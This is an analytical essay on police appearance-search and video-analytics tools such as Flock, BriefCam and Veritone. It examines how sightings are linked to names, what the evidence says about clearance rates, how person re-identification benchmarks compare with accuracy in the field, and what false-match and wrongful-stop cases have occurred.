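Suppose the detective has followed the man in the red shirt through several hours of video. The index contains no names, but the trail shows where he was and when, and other records link some of those places and times to names.

The most useful place is his home. If the last camera to record him at night and the first to record him in the morning are both outside the same house, he probably lives there, though he may have been visiting a friend. Property or tenancy records then give the detective a short list of names. In a building with 300 apartments, the list is too long, and the detective needs other evidence, such as a manager who recognizes his picture.

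Police can identify the man more quickly if he gets into a car. Suppose he gets into a silver hatchback, and a plate reader on the next street records a silver hatchback a few seconds later. The registration gives the owner's name, although somebody else may be driving. Hartford police traced a white van to a suspect this way.

Payment records can also identify a person. If the man buys a coffee at 3:12 p.m., the shop's records may show which card was used at that minute, and the bank has the cardholder's name. Police would usually need a subpoena or the shop's cooperation. The ride-share trip in the Smollett investigation was a similar lead.

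Finally, one of the cameras may have a clear view of the man's face. Schneier, in *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras*, quotes a 404 Media report that Flock's Condor cameras can automatically zoom in on the faces of people walking past. Even if Flock's search doesn't use face recognition, an officer who finds a good picture can put it into another company's face recognition system. According to BuzzFeed News, a BriefCam brochure during the pandemic suggested using face recognition with the company's distance and mask detection to learn who might have violated social-distancing recommendations.

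In each of these cases, someone has to obtain another record and check that it belongs to the right person. Face recognition, by contrast, can produce a name from a single picture if the person is in the database. The need for another record also lets a legislature protect people by requiring a court order before police consult it. This protection is weaker when police already hold the record, as they do with vehicle registrations.

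### How few places and times are enough

The best-known evidence comes from phone location records. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of these records for 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour of a call or message and the antenna that handled it. They picked a few points at random from one person's history and checked how many other histories contained all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people.

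Making the data less precise did little to reduce the share of people who were unique. That share fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would still leave about 79% as many people unique (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79).

Later studies found similar results in other data. De Montjoye and colleagues reported in *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (2015) that four purchases singled out 90% of 1.1 million card users. Being part of a larger population offers little protection. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye estimated in 2021 that four points would single out 93% of the 60 million people in a location dataset.

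Putting a name to a unique record in a dataset requires knowing that a particular person was at those places, but knowing where someone lives and works can be enough. Golle and Partridge calculated in 2009 that at least half of American workers are the only people with their particular combination of home and work census blocks.

None of these figures gives the accuracy of a video search. A phone or card has an account number that connects all its records, whereas appearance search has only resemblance. If four sightings require three links, and each link has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is

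0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73%, assuming the errors are independent. On the other hand, a camera records where someone was to within a few meters and when to within a second, which is far more precise than an antenna and an hour. The phone studies therefore support a conditional claim: if police can link a person's sightings correctly, it takes very few of them to distinguish that person from everyone else.

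### Flock's OS Investigate

Flock is developing OS Investigate, a tool that joins many records, such as those on property, vehicles and payments. It could spare detectives much of the effort of checking each record separately. The tool works mainly with vehicles.

The public knows about Flock's tool from a WIRED investigation published in August 2026. Reporters Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron and a security researcher known as Buchodi found code exposed through Flock's login pages and used it to build a mock-up of the interface. They did not have access to the working tool. According to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, the code showed the prompts, search forms and intended workflows, but not the AI model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers. The mock-up is therefore good evidence of what Flock designed but weaker evidence of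 what an officer can do, because the servers could refuse a request that the interface offers.

Gizmodo's *Flock's New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* reports that the interface of Flock's AI tool contained 69 prepared prompts, which officers can edit. Nineteen of the prompts concern patterns, and 14 need no plate, name or physical description. The officer enters a place, a time period and a kind of behavior, and the tool looks for people or vehicles that match.

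One prompt returns vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Another, meant to find witnesses, returns the vehicles seen most often in a neighborhood during the past 14 days. Many of those vehicles probably belong to people who live there, so the search could also help an officer find out where a car's owner lives. Gizmodo adds that the tool filters out buses, large trucks and business vans, which leaves mostly private cars.

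The tool can connect these vehicle records to police case files, arrest records, 911 dispatch logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. It can use a license plate to find a name, an address, phone numbers, online accounts and relatives. Another prompt starts with people instead of vehicles, directing the tool to find those arrested more than twice in two years, map their homes and produce a detailed "workup" on three of them.

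Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* reports that officers can also draw an area on a map and search it for people by physical description alone. This is closer to the appearance searches that Veritone and BriefCam sell. A pedestrian has no license plate, so officers would have to get a name from something else, such as a home address or a car the person gets into.

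Flock did not dispute the features WIRED described. Its spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, said the company is still developing the tool with a small group of police partners, that the tool is separate from the plate-reader product, and that its capabilities may change before a wider release. Flock also said the tool helps investigators work across information their agencies can already use. That may be true of each record, but the objection is to joining the records, which links a sighting to a name. The Next Web notes that Flock had told the public for years that its cameras "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals". Even if no camera can do so alone, police may be able to identify people by combining records in OS Investigate.

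### Clothing, build and gait

Vendors are right that clothing, unlike a face, is easy to change. Wessler told MIT Technology Review that "biometric data" is far from clearly defined, but generally refers to permanent characteristics such as faces, fingerprints and the way a person walks. Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes* calls body size, which Track uses, a grey area because a person's shape can change.

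For someone who wants to avoid being followed, how long a feature lasts matters more than what a vendor calls it:

| Feature | How long it usually lasts | How it can lead to a name |
|---|---|---|
| Shirt or trousers | A day | Through a home, car or payment on the trail |
| Winter coat, boots or backpack | A season or longer | The same, with more days to search |
| Height and build | Years in most adults | The same, but many people share them |
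| Gait | Often years, though injuries and shoes affect it | Through a recording of a known person walking |
| Face | Decades, with gradual change | Through a database of named pictures |
| License plate | Until the owner replaces it | Through the vehicle registration |

Veritone's published list of Track attributes includes body size, hair and shoes, but not gait. But research systems such as the one by Yao and colleagues are moving towards features that stay the same over time. If commercial products do the same, vendors will no longer be able to argue that people can simply change what the software looks for.

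Changing clothes doesn't always end a trail either. Suppose the man in the red shirt goes home and comes out the next morning in a grey coat. The software may not match the two images, but a detective who knows the house can start a new trail from its front door. If the man lives alone, the detective can be fairly sure that both trails are his.

Whether a search uses faces may also depend only on the software's settings. The French police and gendarmerie bought BriefCam before it had face recognition. The company added the feature in November 2018, according to Duthe, Girault and colleagues' inspection report for the interior ministry, *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (2024). Licenses bought or renewed after that date included it, although nobody in the police had asked for it.

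The inspectors learned of one case in which investigators had used the feature, unlawfully and without finding a suspect. They had to rely on what the police units told them, because the software deleted its logs after 365 days and did not record which features people had used. They also thought investigators had little interest in face recognition, because people who commit serious crimes usually hide their faces. If so, French police had reasons to want BriefCam's other filters besides getting around the restrictions on face recognition.

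### Skin color, sex and age

The argument that people can change their appearance does not apply to skin color or age. These traits rarely identify anyone on their own, but they narrow a search and let police sort a crowd by characteristics that have often been grounds for discrimination.

The best-documented case is IBM's work with the New York City Police Department, which began using the company's video software in March 2010 at a counterterrorism center in Lower Manhattan. Type Investigations' *IBM Used NYPD Surveillance Footage to Develop Technology* (2018), based on internal IBM documents and interviews with engineers, found that by 2012 IBM was using footage of New Yorkers to develop searches by age, gender, hair color, facial hair and skin tone. Some of the images came from cameras at subway turnstiles.

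The department confirmed that a few counterterrorism officials had access to a test version with skin-tone search in the summer of 2012. It said it had told them not to use that feature, to avoid any appearance of "technological racial profiling", and had explicitly declined such tools. It also said it tested the software on fewer than 50 cameras, stopped using it in 2016, and knew of no arrest or prosecution involving the software.

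Rick Kjeldsen, a former IBM researcher who worked on the program, called this account misleading. "No company is going to spend money where there's not customer interest," he said. Both sides could be partly right, since the department may have shown interest during development and later decided against the feature. In either case, IBM used police cameras to help build a search that it could sell to others.

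IBM released some of these features in a 2013 product. A 2017 version for body cameras let users search for people by tags such as "Asian", "Black" and "White", and New York's police say they rejected it because of the ethnicity search. Campus police at California State University, Northridge, adopted IBM's software. When asked whether officers had used its filters for clothing color, hair color and skin tone, a captain said yes and described a sexual assault case in which such filters helped detectives find two suspects and reconstruct their evening. It is unclear from the answer how much the skin tone filter contributed. IBM withdrew its video analytics product in 2019, according to Type Investigations' *IBM Withdraws Video Analytics Surveillance Product Following Media Scrutiny* (2019).

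BriefCam's 2025 guide still lists filters for men, women and children, but none for skin color. The Algorithm Register, where the Dutch government describes its software, lists the same three categories for the BriefCam system that Dutch police use. These filters are useful in cases like the one BriefCam describes of a child missing on a cruise ship.

Leaving skin color off the menu of search options prevents some searches for it but not all. Users of description search can still type a skin color unless the software blocks the word, and 404 Media found references to race in some police queries. Track does not fully exclude skin color either, because its algorithm, according to Veritone, still compares skin tone even though users cannot search by it.

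An outside tester could measure how much skin tone affects the results by filming people with different skin tones in identical clothes, searching with a picture of each person, and counting how often the top results show people with the same skin tone. If that happens much more often than chance would predict, the software is searching by skin color, even if its menu doesn't offer that option.

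## Whether it solves more crimes

Police justify these searches mainly by the crimes they help solve. Testing that claim requires knowing how many of the cases solved with a search would otherwise have stayed unsolved. Suppose detectives use the software in 100 shootings and solve 50. If they would have solved 45 of those without it, the software led to five more solved cases. It may also have saved time on the other 45, but that is a separate benefit.

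Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the software by looking at similar cases, places or periods. Most of their studies evaluate cameras, plate readers or entire crime centers, so search software is at most one part of what they measure.

### How often footage helps

*The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool* (Ashby, 2017) analyzed 251,195 crimes that British Transport Police recorded on the railways from 2011 to 2015. At the end of each investigation, a supervisor had to state whether camera footage had been useful and, if not, why. Footage was available in 45% of cases and useful in 29%. The last column below is a judgment about software that Ashby did not study.

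| What happened | Share of crimes | Could search software have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| No camera covered the place | 29.2% | No |
| Officers did not request the footage | 20.1% | Sometimes, if the viewing time put them off |
| The system was faulty or had recorded over the footage | 5.3% | No |
| Officers viewed the footage but it did not show the incident | 10.5% | Sometimes, if they missed something |
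| The images were too poor | 4.9% | Rarely |
| Officers got the wrong images | 0.5% | Rarely |
| The footage was useful | 29.4% | It might have saved time or led to more footage |

Most of the room for improvement is in the roughly 31% of crimes in which officers did not request footage or watched it without seeing the incident. The actual gain would probably be much smaller, because officers often do not need footage once they have solved a case by other means.

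Search software should help most when nobody knows when the crime happened. If a bicycle disappears during a working day, an officer may not think eight hours of video is worth watching. Ashby found that the longer the period in which the crime could have occurred, the less likely footage was to be available or useful. But police knew the time to within ten minutes in 54% of cases, which left little footage from the scene to watch. In those cases, the software could help mainly by letting police follow the offender on other cameras.

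Police solved 56% of railway robberies with useful footage and 9% of those without. Ashby warns that this comparison cannot show that the footage caused the difference. For example, footage was more often available for serious crimes, perhaps because officers tried harder to get it. Railways also have far more cameras than most places.

*How do police use CCTV footage in criminal investigations?*, an Australian survey, found that two-thirds of investigators had received footage of a suspect but only one-third had received footage of the incident. Appearance search could help find such a suspect in other recordings, but the survey measured the value of footage, not of search software.

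### Crime centers

Hartford's police use BriefCam, so their results are more relevant here. Barao and Mastroianni (2024), in *Creating Solvability With Real-Time Crime Centers (RTCCs)*, compared solved and unsolved cases among the city's 243 shootings. Their percentages imply that police solved about 58% of cases with relevant video and 27% of those without. After the researchers adjusted for other features of each case, such as helpful witnesses, the odds of solving a case were 5.4 times as high with video.

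The article describes this as making cases "442% more likely to be solved", but that figure refers to the odds, not the probability. A case with a 27% chance of being solved has odds of 0.27/0.73, or 0.37. Multiplying by 5.4 gives odds of 2, or a 67% chance. The probability is therefore about two and a half times as high, which is still a large difference.

However, the researchers counted video only if it showed the incident, a suspect, a vehicle or something else helpful. If analysts found only unhelpful recordings, the case counted as having no video, which makes video look more effective than it is. The study also doesn't separate clips analysts found with BriefCam from those they found by watching footage themselves or by visiting a shop. Searches of plate-reader data, which analysts ran in 32% of cases, had no statistically significant effect.

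In Miami, Guerette and Przeszlowski compared 648 violent crimes that the crime center had assisted with a random sample of other violent crimes. Barao and Mastroianni report that the assisted cases had 66% higher odds of being solved and that staff used camera footage in 87% of them. But the center assisted only 3% of violent crimes, and staff may have chosen cases that already had promising leads. Guerette and Przeszlowski adjusted for the differences they could measure, which may not include a detective's sense that a case is solvable. Assisted cases took about as long to solve as the others, even though the tools are supposed to save time.

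The Seattle Police Department's *New Analysis* (2026), which covers 220,000 responses to 911 calls, reports that officers were three times as likely to make an arrest when crime-center analysts helped. This comparison has the same problem, since analysts may be more likely to join calls where a suspect is still nearby. The University of Pennsylvania is conducting an independent evaluation.

Chicago provides stronger evidence because it opened real-time crime centers in 20 of its 23 police districts at different times between 2017 and 2019. Arietti (2023), in *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?*, compared the change in case clearance in each district after its center opened with the change over the same period in districts that did not yet have one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of citywide changes.

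The centers were associated with relative increases in the clearance rate of 5% for violent crime and 12% for property crime. The clearance rate is the share of crimes police count as solved. Applied to the average rates over the study period, these increases would raise violent-crime clearance from about 40% to 42% and property-crime clearance from 16.5% to 18.5%.

These modest gains depend partly on which cases count as solved. Police can clear a case "by exception" when they have enough evidence to arrest someone but cannot do so, for example because the suspect has died. When Arietti left out such cases, the effects on violent and property crime were no longer statistically significant, though the effect on all crime together remained. Each center combined cameras, gunshot detectors, databases, daily briefings and new staff, so Arietti could not tell which of these mattered.

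Other crime centers do even less with video. *Addressing Violence and Gun Crime in Tallahassee and Leon County, Florida* (Stults, Brancale and colleagues, 2026) found that vehicle recoveries and arrests on warrants improved relative to their earlier trends after a regional center opened, but other results were mixed. In 2025 the center's analysts reviewed 68,422 plate-reader hits but logged only 233 hours of camera surveillance. Any improvement the center produced therefore probably came more from plate readers than from searching video for clothing.

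A center can also change the number of crimes police know about. Lawrence, Peterson and March (2025), in *The relationship between crime information centers and crime*, found that Baltimore's district centers were generally associated with more recorded crime, probably because police detected incidents that nobody would have reported. If police solve a smaller share of these additional crimes than of other crimes, the clearance rate can fall even when they solve more cases.

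### Plate readers

Researchers have studied license plate readers for longer than video search, with modest results. Two randomized trials of readers on patrol cars found no reduction in vehicle theft, although one produced more arrests. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, rates this use of plate readers as "ineffective".

*The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) examines fixed license plate readers in Charlotte, North Carolina. According to Reason Foundation, a simple comparison showed that police solved more robberies and vehicle thefts in areas with the most cameras, but the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance after the researchers accounted for differences between cases. They also couldn't separate the effect of the cameras from that of the city's crime center.

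In City Journal, Mourtgos and Adams, two criminologists who used to be police officers, describe a much larger study of theirs from 2026. They compared 216 agencies that had installed fixed readers with about 1,800 that had not. Vehicle thefts fell by about 11% in the following year, and clearance of vehicle thefts rose by about 16%. Nationally, police cleared only 8.2% of vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023, so an increase of that size would bring the rate to about 9.5%. Clearance began rising before the readers went live, perhaps because agencies bought them as part of a wider effort against car theft. Flock Safety supplied the installation data but did not fund the study.

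These findings make it plausible that plate readers help solve some crimes, but they provide little evidence about searches made without a license plate number.

### "100% homicide solve rates"

In its February 2025 product announcement, Flock Safety credited its plate readers with helping police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and Cobb County, Georgia, achieve "100% homicide solve rates". The same announcement introduced FreeForm, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of description search. Flock also didn't give dates, numbers of homicides or earlier solve rates. If a city already solved 95% of its homicides, plate readers could have raised the rate by at most five percentage points. Flock could choose its examples from more than 4,800 agencies, some of which would have had years with very high solve rates without its cameras.

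One city's figures can't show what caused a change, even with an earlier rate for comparison. The City of Cleveland's *Case Closure Rate Following Flock ALPR Implementation* (2026) compares 2021 and 2022 with 2024 and 2025. The share of robberies, assaults and burglaries that police closed rose from 15.5% to 18.7%. Statistical tests showed that the rise was very unlikely to be due to chance, but they can't rule out other causes, and the city acknowledges that the analysis is not "a full causal evaluation".

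Allowing for a missing month in the second period, Cleveland's police closed about 335 cases a month before the cameras and 346 after, a rise of 3%. Over the same time, the number of cases fell by 14%, from about 2,160 a month to 1,850. Most of the improvement in the share of cases closed therefore came from having fewer cases, which may have given detectives more time for each one.

In Atlanta, whether cameras seem to help solve more crimes depends on which years are compared. Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes* gives clearance rates for vehicle theft of 9.9% in 2021, 3.9% in 2024 and 10.2% in 2025. Comparing 2021 with 2024 could suggest that the cameras failed, while comparing 2024 with 2025 could suggest that they more than doubled the rate. But a wave of thefts exploiting a weakness in Kia cars came and went during those years, and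 may have affected the rate.

Flock Safety has also claimed that police use its products to solve 10% of reported crime in the United States, or 700,000 crimes a year. This figure comes from a survey of its customers and counts cases in which the product played a part, including those police would have solved without it. Flock employees did the study, and two academics oversaw it. One of the academics, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, told 404 Media, "I personally would have done things much differently" (*Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*).

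### Time with and without the software

No published trial seems to have timed analysts on the same footage with and without search software. Hartford's claim to have searched two hours of video in three minutes describes one search and does not show how much a careful viewer would have found in the same recordings.

Britain may soon have better evidence. Biometric Update reports that two police forces are testing an AI tool said to speed up video search by 60%. This could mean that a ten-hour search takes four hours, or that staff get through 60% more video per hour, which would cut the search to just over six hours. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, began its *Evaluation of object recognition software in policing* in January 2026. It is the only evaluation that appears to isolate this kind of software. It was due to finish in April, but no results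 seem to be public yet.

The time a search tool saves could help solve more crimes if detectives spend it on other cases. Barao and Mastroianni cite research from Boston, where police solved about 11% of both fatal and nonfatal shootings within two days. After that, they solved another 33% of the fatal shootings but only another 8% of the nonfatal ones. Homicide detectives had more time and resources, though witnesses were also more willing to help when the victim had died. The comparison suggests that extra time can help, but it doesn't show how much time a search tool would save.

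### Costs and missing records

Arietti puts the cost of Chicago's centers at about $10.6 million for rooms and technology, plus $600,000 a year. Staff can cost more than the equipment. Each center has two officers, a supervisor and an analyst, or 80 people across 20 centers. If each person costs the city $100,000 a year, that adds $8 million annually. In Tallahassee, shared running costs were $317,427 in 2023 and an estimated $72,000 in 2024, but each agency pays its analysts separately. These figures don't separate out the price of the search software, so we can't calculate what it costs per additional crime solved.

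Police records also make such a calculation difficult. Arietti cites a survey of 44 agencies with crime centers, in which fewer than half documented the centers' effects on outcomes such as crime or clearance rates. Mourtgos and Adams note in City Journal that fewer than 3% of the plate searches in one Missouri city were tied to a criminal case. Without that link, nobody can count the searches that failed to help an investigation. For video, a department would also need to record which tool found each clip, how long the work took and whether the clip changed the investigation.

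### A trial that could settle it

To test speed and accuracy, researchers could give analysts footage from closed cases and randomly choose who gets the software. Some recordings should not contain the suspect, so that the experiment also measures how often analysts pick someone else.

To find out whether the software solves more crimes, researchers would need a trial on new cases. When someone reports a crime near a working camera, a computer would randomly assign the case to ordinary video review or to review with the software. Both groups would have the same cameras, analysts and plate readers, so any lasting difference would come from the software. Assigning cases before anyone requests footage would also include crimes for which officers would not otherwise have requested it. The trial could exclude missing children and other emergencies so that nobody in immediate danger is denied a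 faster search.

The main outcome should be the share of cases in which prosecutors file charges within, say, six months, since an arrest may be a mistake. Researchers should count each case in its original group even if a detective breaks the rules and uses the software. Otherwise, detectives could move their most promising cases into the software group and make the software look more effective than it is.

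Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose police normally solve 30% of these cases and the software raises that to 35%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,372 cases,

or 2,744 in total. At Hartford's rate of 243 shootings in two years, that would take more than 22 years. Cleveland, however, recorded 2,779 robberies in the 23 months after its cameras arrived that it analyzed. A city of that size could finish the trial in about two years using robberies alone, if nearly all of them happened near a camera, and several cities together could finish sooner.

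## How often it points to the wrong person

A search that helps police solve a crime may also return people who had nothing to do with it. Neither vendors nor police departments seem to publish how often appearance search returns the wrong person. The best available figures come from academic benchmarks, collections of labelled images that researchers use to compare methods.

### What the benchmark scores mean

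Researchers usually report two scores. Rank-1 accuracy, as *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2026) explains, is the probability that the first result shows the right person. Mean average precision, or mAP, measures the quality of the whole ranked list. Suppose the collection holds two images of the person and the software ranks them first and fourth. At first place, one result out of one is correct. At fourth place, two out of four are. The average precision of this search is the average of those two shares:

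(1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75

The mAP is the mean of this figure over all searches in the test. By rank-1 accuracy, the same search is a complete success, even though two strangers rank above the second image of the right person.

The best scores for query by example are very high. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANFI*, report 96.8% rank-1 accuracy and 95.7% mAP on Market-1501, a widely used benchmark with six cameras and 1,501 people. On MSMT17, which has 15 cameras and 4,101 people, their scores are 90.3% and 82.9%.

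Searching by description is less accurate. *Harnessing Weak Pair Uncertainty for Text-based Person Search* (2026) reports that the first result was the right person in 77.9% of searches on CUHK-PEDES, the most common benchmark for this task, and that the right person was among the first ten results in 94.6%. *ROGLE* (2026) reports a first-result accuracy of 76.9% on the same benchmark and about 65% to 67% on two others. At these rates, a detective who trusted the first result would be wrong more than a fifth of the time, but would usually find the right person by looking through the first ten.

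Even these scores come from fairly easy conditions. According to *STaG* (2026), the CUHK-PEDES test contains only 3,074 images of 1,000 people, and its descriptions average 23 words. A witness who remembers only "a man with a red backpack" gives the software much less detail to search with.

### Why the scores overstate accuracy in the field

*Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (Fauzan, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Market-1501 search collection has 15,913 images. A city that records two million tracks a day has about 126 times as many items to search after one day, and the larger collection will contain more lookalikes. Researchers using the benchmark search only for people who are in its collection, so they never test whether the software can detect that a person is absent.

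Software can also score higher under the test rules without getting any better at recognizing people. The Market-1501 benchmark does not count correct matches from the same camera as the query image, but it leaves images of other people from that camera in the results. Fauzan and colleagues raised mean average precision (mAP) by 2.2 points by adding a rule that moved every image from that camera down the list. If a detective used this rule to check whether a robber had returned to the same corner, it would push the correct images down too.

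Image quality also varies more in the field. Researchers remove images labelled as junk from the Market-1501 collection before testing, but a police index has no such labels. When Li and colleagues tested only the 10% of queries on which their basic model performed worst, mAP fell from 95.7% to 66.1%. A police search may well start from a picture this difficult, since investigators cannot choose how clearly a camera records a suspect.

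Lighting and camera position also affect search results. In an example from *Thinking Before Matching* (2026), a severe change in lighting led a standard model to rank a different person on a bicycle first. Fauzan and colleagues found that average precision ranged from 80% to 90% depending on which of the six Market-1501 cameras took the query image.

These results don't isolate the effect of low resolution. The Market-1501 images are only 128 by 64 pixels, so the benchmark shows that software can match people without sharp pictures. However, BriefCam's minimum size for classifying clothing is a quarter of that pixel count, and the benchmark scores don't show how well matching works at that size.

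### Changed clothes and unfamiliar cameras

The standard benchmarks assume that people keep the same clothes on. *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tests a method designed to ignore clothing, using PRCC, a benchmark of 221 people in two outfits each. The top match was the right person in 100% of searches when the clothes stayed the same and 74.4% when they changed (rank-1 accuracy). An older general-purpose model, TransReID, fell from 100% to 46.6%.

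On LTCC, where 152 people wear about five outfits each, Kim and Kim's method scored 85.4% in the general test and 56.1% when clothes changed. DIFFER, a 2025 method, scored 58.2% when clothes changed, but Kim and Kim suspect that its developers' different test setup may explain the advantage.

The software is improving. In Kim and Kim's comparison, the best rank-1 accuracy on PRCC with changed clothes rose from 55.2% for a 2022 method to 68.5% for a 2025 method and 74.4% for their own. But Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026), in *MINER*, still call matching people across outfits "an open problem".

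When a suspect has changed clothes, a wrong match is also likely to be someone dressed as the suspect was before. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a standard model, used to search for someone who had changed outfits, picked a stranger in similar clothes. Another model, designed to ignore clothing, failed when the person had not changed, because it ignored useful evidence. An investigator usually doesn't know whether the suspect changed, and so cannot easily tell which kind of model to trust.

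New cameras are another source of errors. Li and colleagues compared nine methods that improve a ranked list by using similar images in the collection. When the training and test images came from the same benchmark, all nine raised mAP, by 1.5 to 5.4 points. The researchers then trained on Market-1501 and tested on SYSU-MM01, which also includes infrared images. Eight methods lowered mAP, by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and the ninth raised it by only 0.2. All nine still helped on a third benchmark, CUHK03. These figures are changes in accuracy, not overall accuracy, but they show that a method that works on one camera network can make results worse on another, so a city would need to test a product on its own cameras.

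### Sex and skin tone

There seem to be no published error rates by sex or skin tone for appearance search. The nearest evidence is about face recognition. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* notes that early face recognition systems learned from images of mostly white men and made errors when matching Black and Brown women. Appearance software could have a similar weakness if its training images leave some groups out. But this software relies heavily on clothing and build, so face recognition error rates can't be applied to it.

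Products that compare skin tone, as Veritone's Track does, may also wrongly match some groups of people more often than others. If the suspect is Black and most people on the street are white, most of the false matches could be of the few other Black passers-by.

Where a city puts its cameras also affects who is likely to be falsely matched. The Innocence Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against the city of Norfolk, Virginia, cites a statistical analysis showing that the city's license plate readers are mainly in majority-Black neighborhoods. The brief argues for one side of the case and concerns plates, but the point applies to any camera search. Someone the cameras record ten times a day has about ten times as many chances of a false match as someone they record once, even if the software is equally accurate for both.

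A tester could measure such differences by searching for people known to be absent from the footage, using the same threshold every time, and counting the false matches for each group.

### How a small error rate produces many wrong results

The numbers in this example are an illustration and do not describe any real product. Suppose a city's 1,000 cameras record two million tracks in a day, and ten of those tracks show the suspect. The software finds 90% of the suspect's tracks, so its recall is 90%. It also wrongly returns 0.1% of everyone else's tracks, which is its false-match rate. A search of the whole city returns

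10 × 0.90 = 9 right results

1,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 2,000 wrong results

Only about one result in 220 shows the suspect, although the software is wrong about just one stranger in a thousand.

Now suppose the detective knows roughly where and when the suspect was, and searches five cameras for one hour. If people pass the cameras evenly throughout the day, the search covers

2,000,000 × 5/1,000 × 1/24 ≈ 417 tracks

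If two of these are the suspect's, the software returns about 1.8 right results and 0.4 wrong ones on average.

The third row of the table applies the same error rates to the mix of images in Fauzan and colleagues' validation test, where 1.23% of comparisons between cameras were true matches:

| Search | Tracks or comparisons | Suspect's | Right results | Wrong results | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
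| Whole city, one day | 2,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| Five cameras, one hour | 417 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 81% |
| Benchmark mix | 100,000 | 1,230 | 1,107 | 99 | 92% |

The same software therefore performs very poorly across a city despite its excellent benchmark scores. For even half of the citywide results to be correct, the vendor would have to cut the false-match rate to about one in 220,000.

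A ranked list makes the citywide search more useful than its low precision suggests, because the suspect's tracks may be near the top, and the detective might find them without looking at all 2,000 wrong results. But if the suspect never passed a camera, every result shows someone else.

The narrow search can go wrong in this way too. If the suspect was somewhere else during that hour, the chance that the software still returns at least one person is

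1 − 0.999^417 ≈ 0.34,

or about one in three, assuming that errors are independent. The detective who gets a single result from five well-chosen cameras may feel quite sure of it, so this could be the more dangerous mistake.

Time and place can also make the software more accurate. Fauzan and colleagues trained a model on how long people usually took to get from one camera to another. Combined with the rule about same-camera images, this raised rank-1 accuracy from 94.3% to 98.4%. Part of the gain came from the rule, but the rest disappeared when the researchers scrambled the times in the training data, so the times did help tell people apart.

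The extra information helped mainly when the two sightings were close together, and it could also mislead. In one search, the model moved the wrong person to first place because that person had appeared on another camera only 600 frames after the query image. The researchers wrote that such a model ranks people by how plausible the match is, rather than by whether they are the same person.

Plate readers give some idea of how rarely search results help police. The Innocence Project cites a study of the police in Piedmont, California, in which 99.7% of plate-reader hits from 2013 to 2019 produced no investigative lead. Most of those hits were probably correct readings of irrelevant cars, so the figure measures usefulness, not accuracy. A clothing search can likewise return people who match the description but are irrelevant, and it can also mistake one person for another.

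### Mistakes about objects and actions

Some searches look for an event or an object, such as someone with a gun. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing how well AI models recognize events in real police footage. The benchmark uses 185 hours of public body-camera video from police in Washington, D.C., California, Illinois and Texas. Thirty-three students labelled clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. Princeton Engineering describes the study in *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (September 2026).

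The researchers tested 12 models, including versions of Gemini and GPT. The most accurate model correctly identified what was happening in a one-minute clip about 77% of the time, and the least accurate 11%. Even the best models had trouble with high-risk actions such as drawing a weapon. The researchers blame the training videos, which are mostly staged, clear and well lit, while body-camera footage is grainy and shaky.

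The study did not test matching a person across cameras, so a 23% error rate can't be used as the error rate of appearance search. It also did not include the specialized products that police buy. The models it names were more than a year old by September 2026, and newer ones may do better, although Princeton Engineering reports slow progress on this kind of video. The study does show that software can misjudge an event even when the footage contains it. An officer who searches for every clip with a drawn gun could miss some and get clips that show something else.

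Police sometimes act on such a mistake within minutes. QOSHE's *False arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) reports that in October 2025 an AI-enhanced camera mistook a bag of Doritos in the pocket of Taki Allen, a 17-year-old in Baltimore, for a gun. Officers drew their weapons, handcuffed him and searched him, and found only the bag. The mistake came from a live alert about an object, not a search for a particular person. But if a video index stored the same kind of label, a later search for people with guns could return footage of him.

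### A correct match to the wrong driver

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a search for a person by clothing leading to a wrongful arrest. Such arrests may be rare, or police may seldom disclose the search, so that the person arrested never learns how police got their name. The best-documented mistakes involve face recognition, as with the Tennessee woman who spent five months in jail, or license plate readers.

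One plate-reader case resembles appearance search because police started from a description of the car rather than a plate. After a drive-by shooting in Detroit, witnesses described the car as a Dodge Charger. The Innocence Project, citing the Detroit Free Press, writes that officers looked up the Chargers that plate readers had recorded near the scene. One of them, recorded two miles away, belonged to Isoke Robinson.

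Officers went to Robinson's home, handcuffed her, put her two-year-old son in the back of a patrol car and impounded the Charger for three weeks. The car in the shooting had no fog lights, while hers were intact.

Robinson did own a Charger, and the reader had recorded it correctly. The officers mistakenly treated a car of the right model as the car in the shooting. Better software would not have prevented this, because even a perfect search for Chargers would have returned hers.

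Chrisanna Elser's case in Colorado also combined a correct record with a weak inference. The record showed her truck near a package theft. The other evidence, according to the Innocence Project, was doorbell video of someone who generally resembled her. As far as the brief shows, a person made that comparison without matching software.

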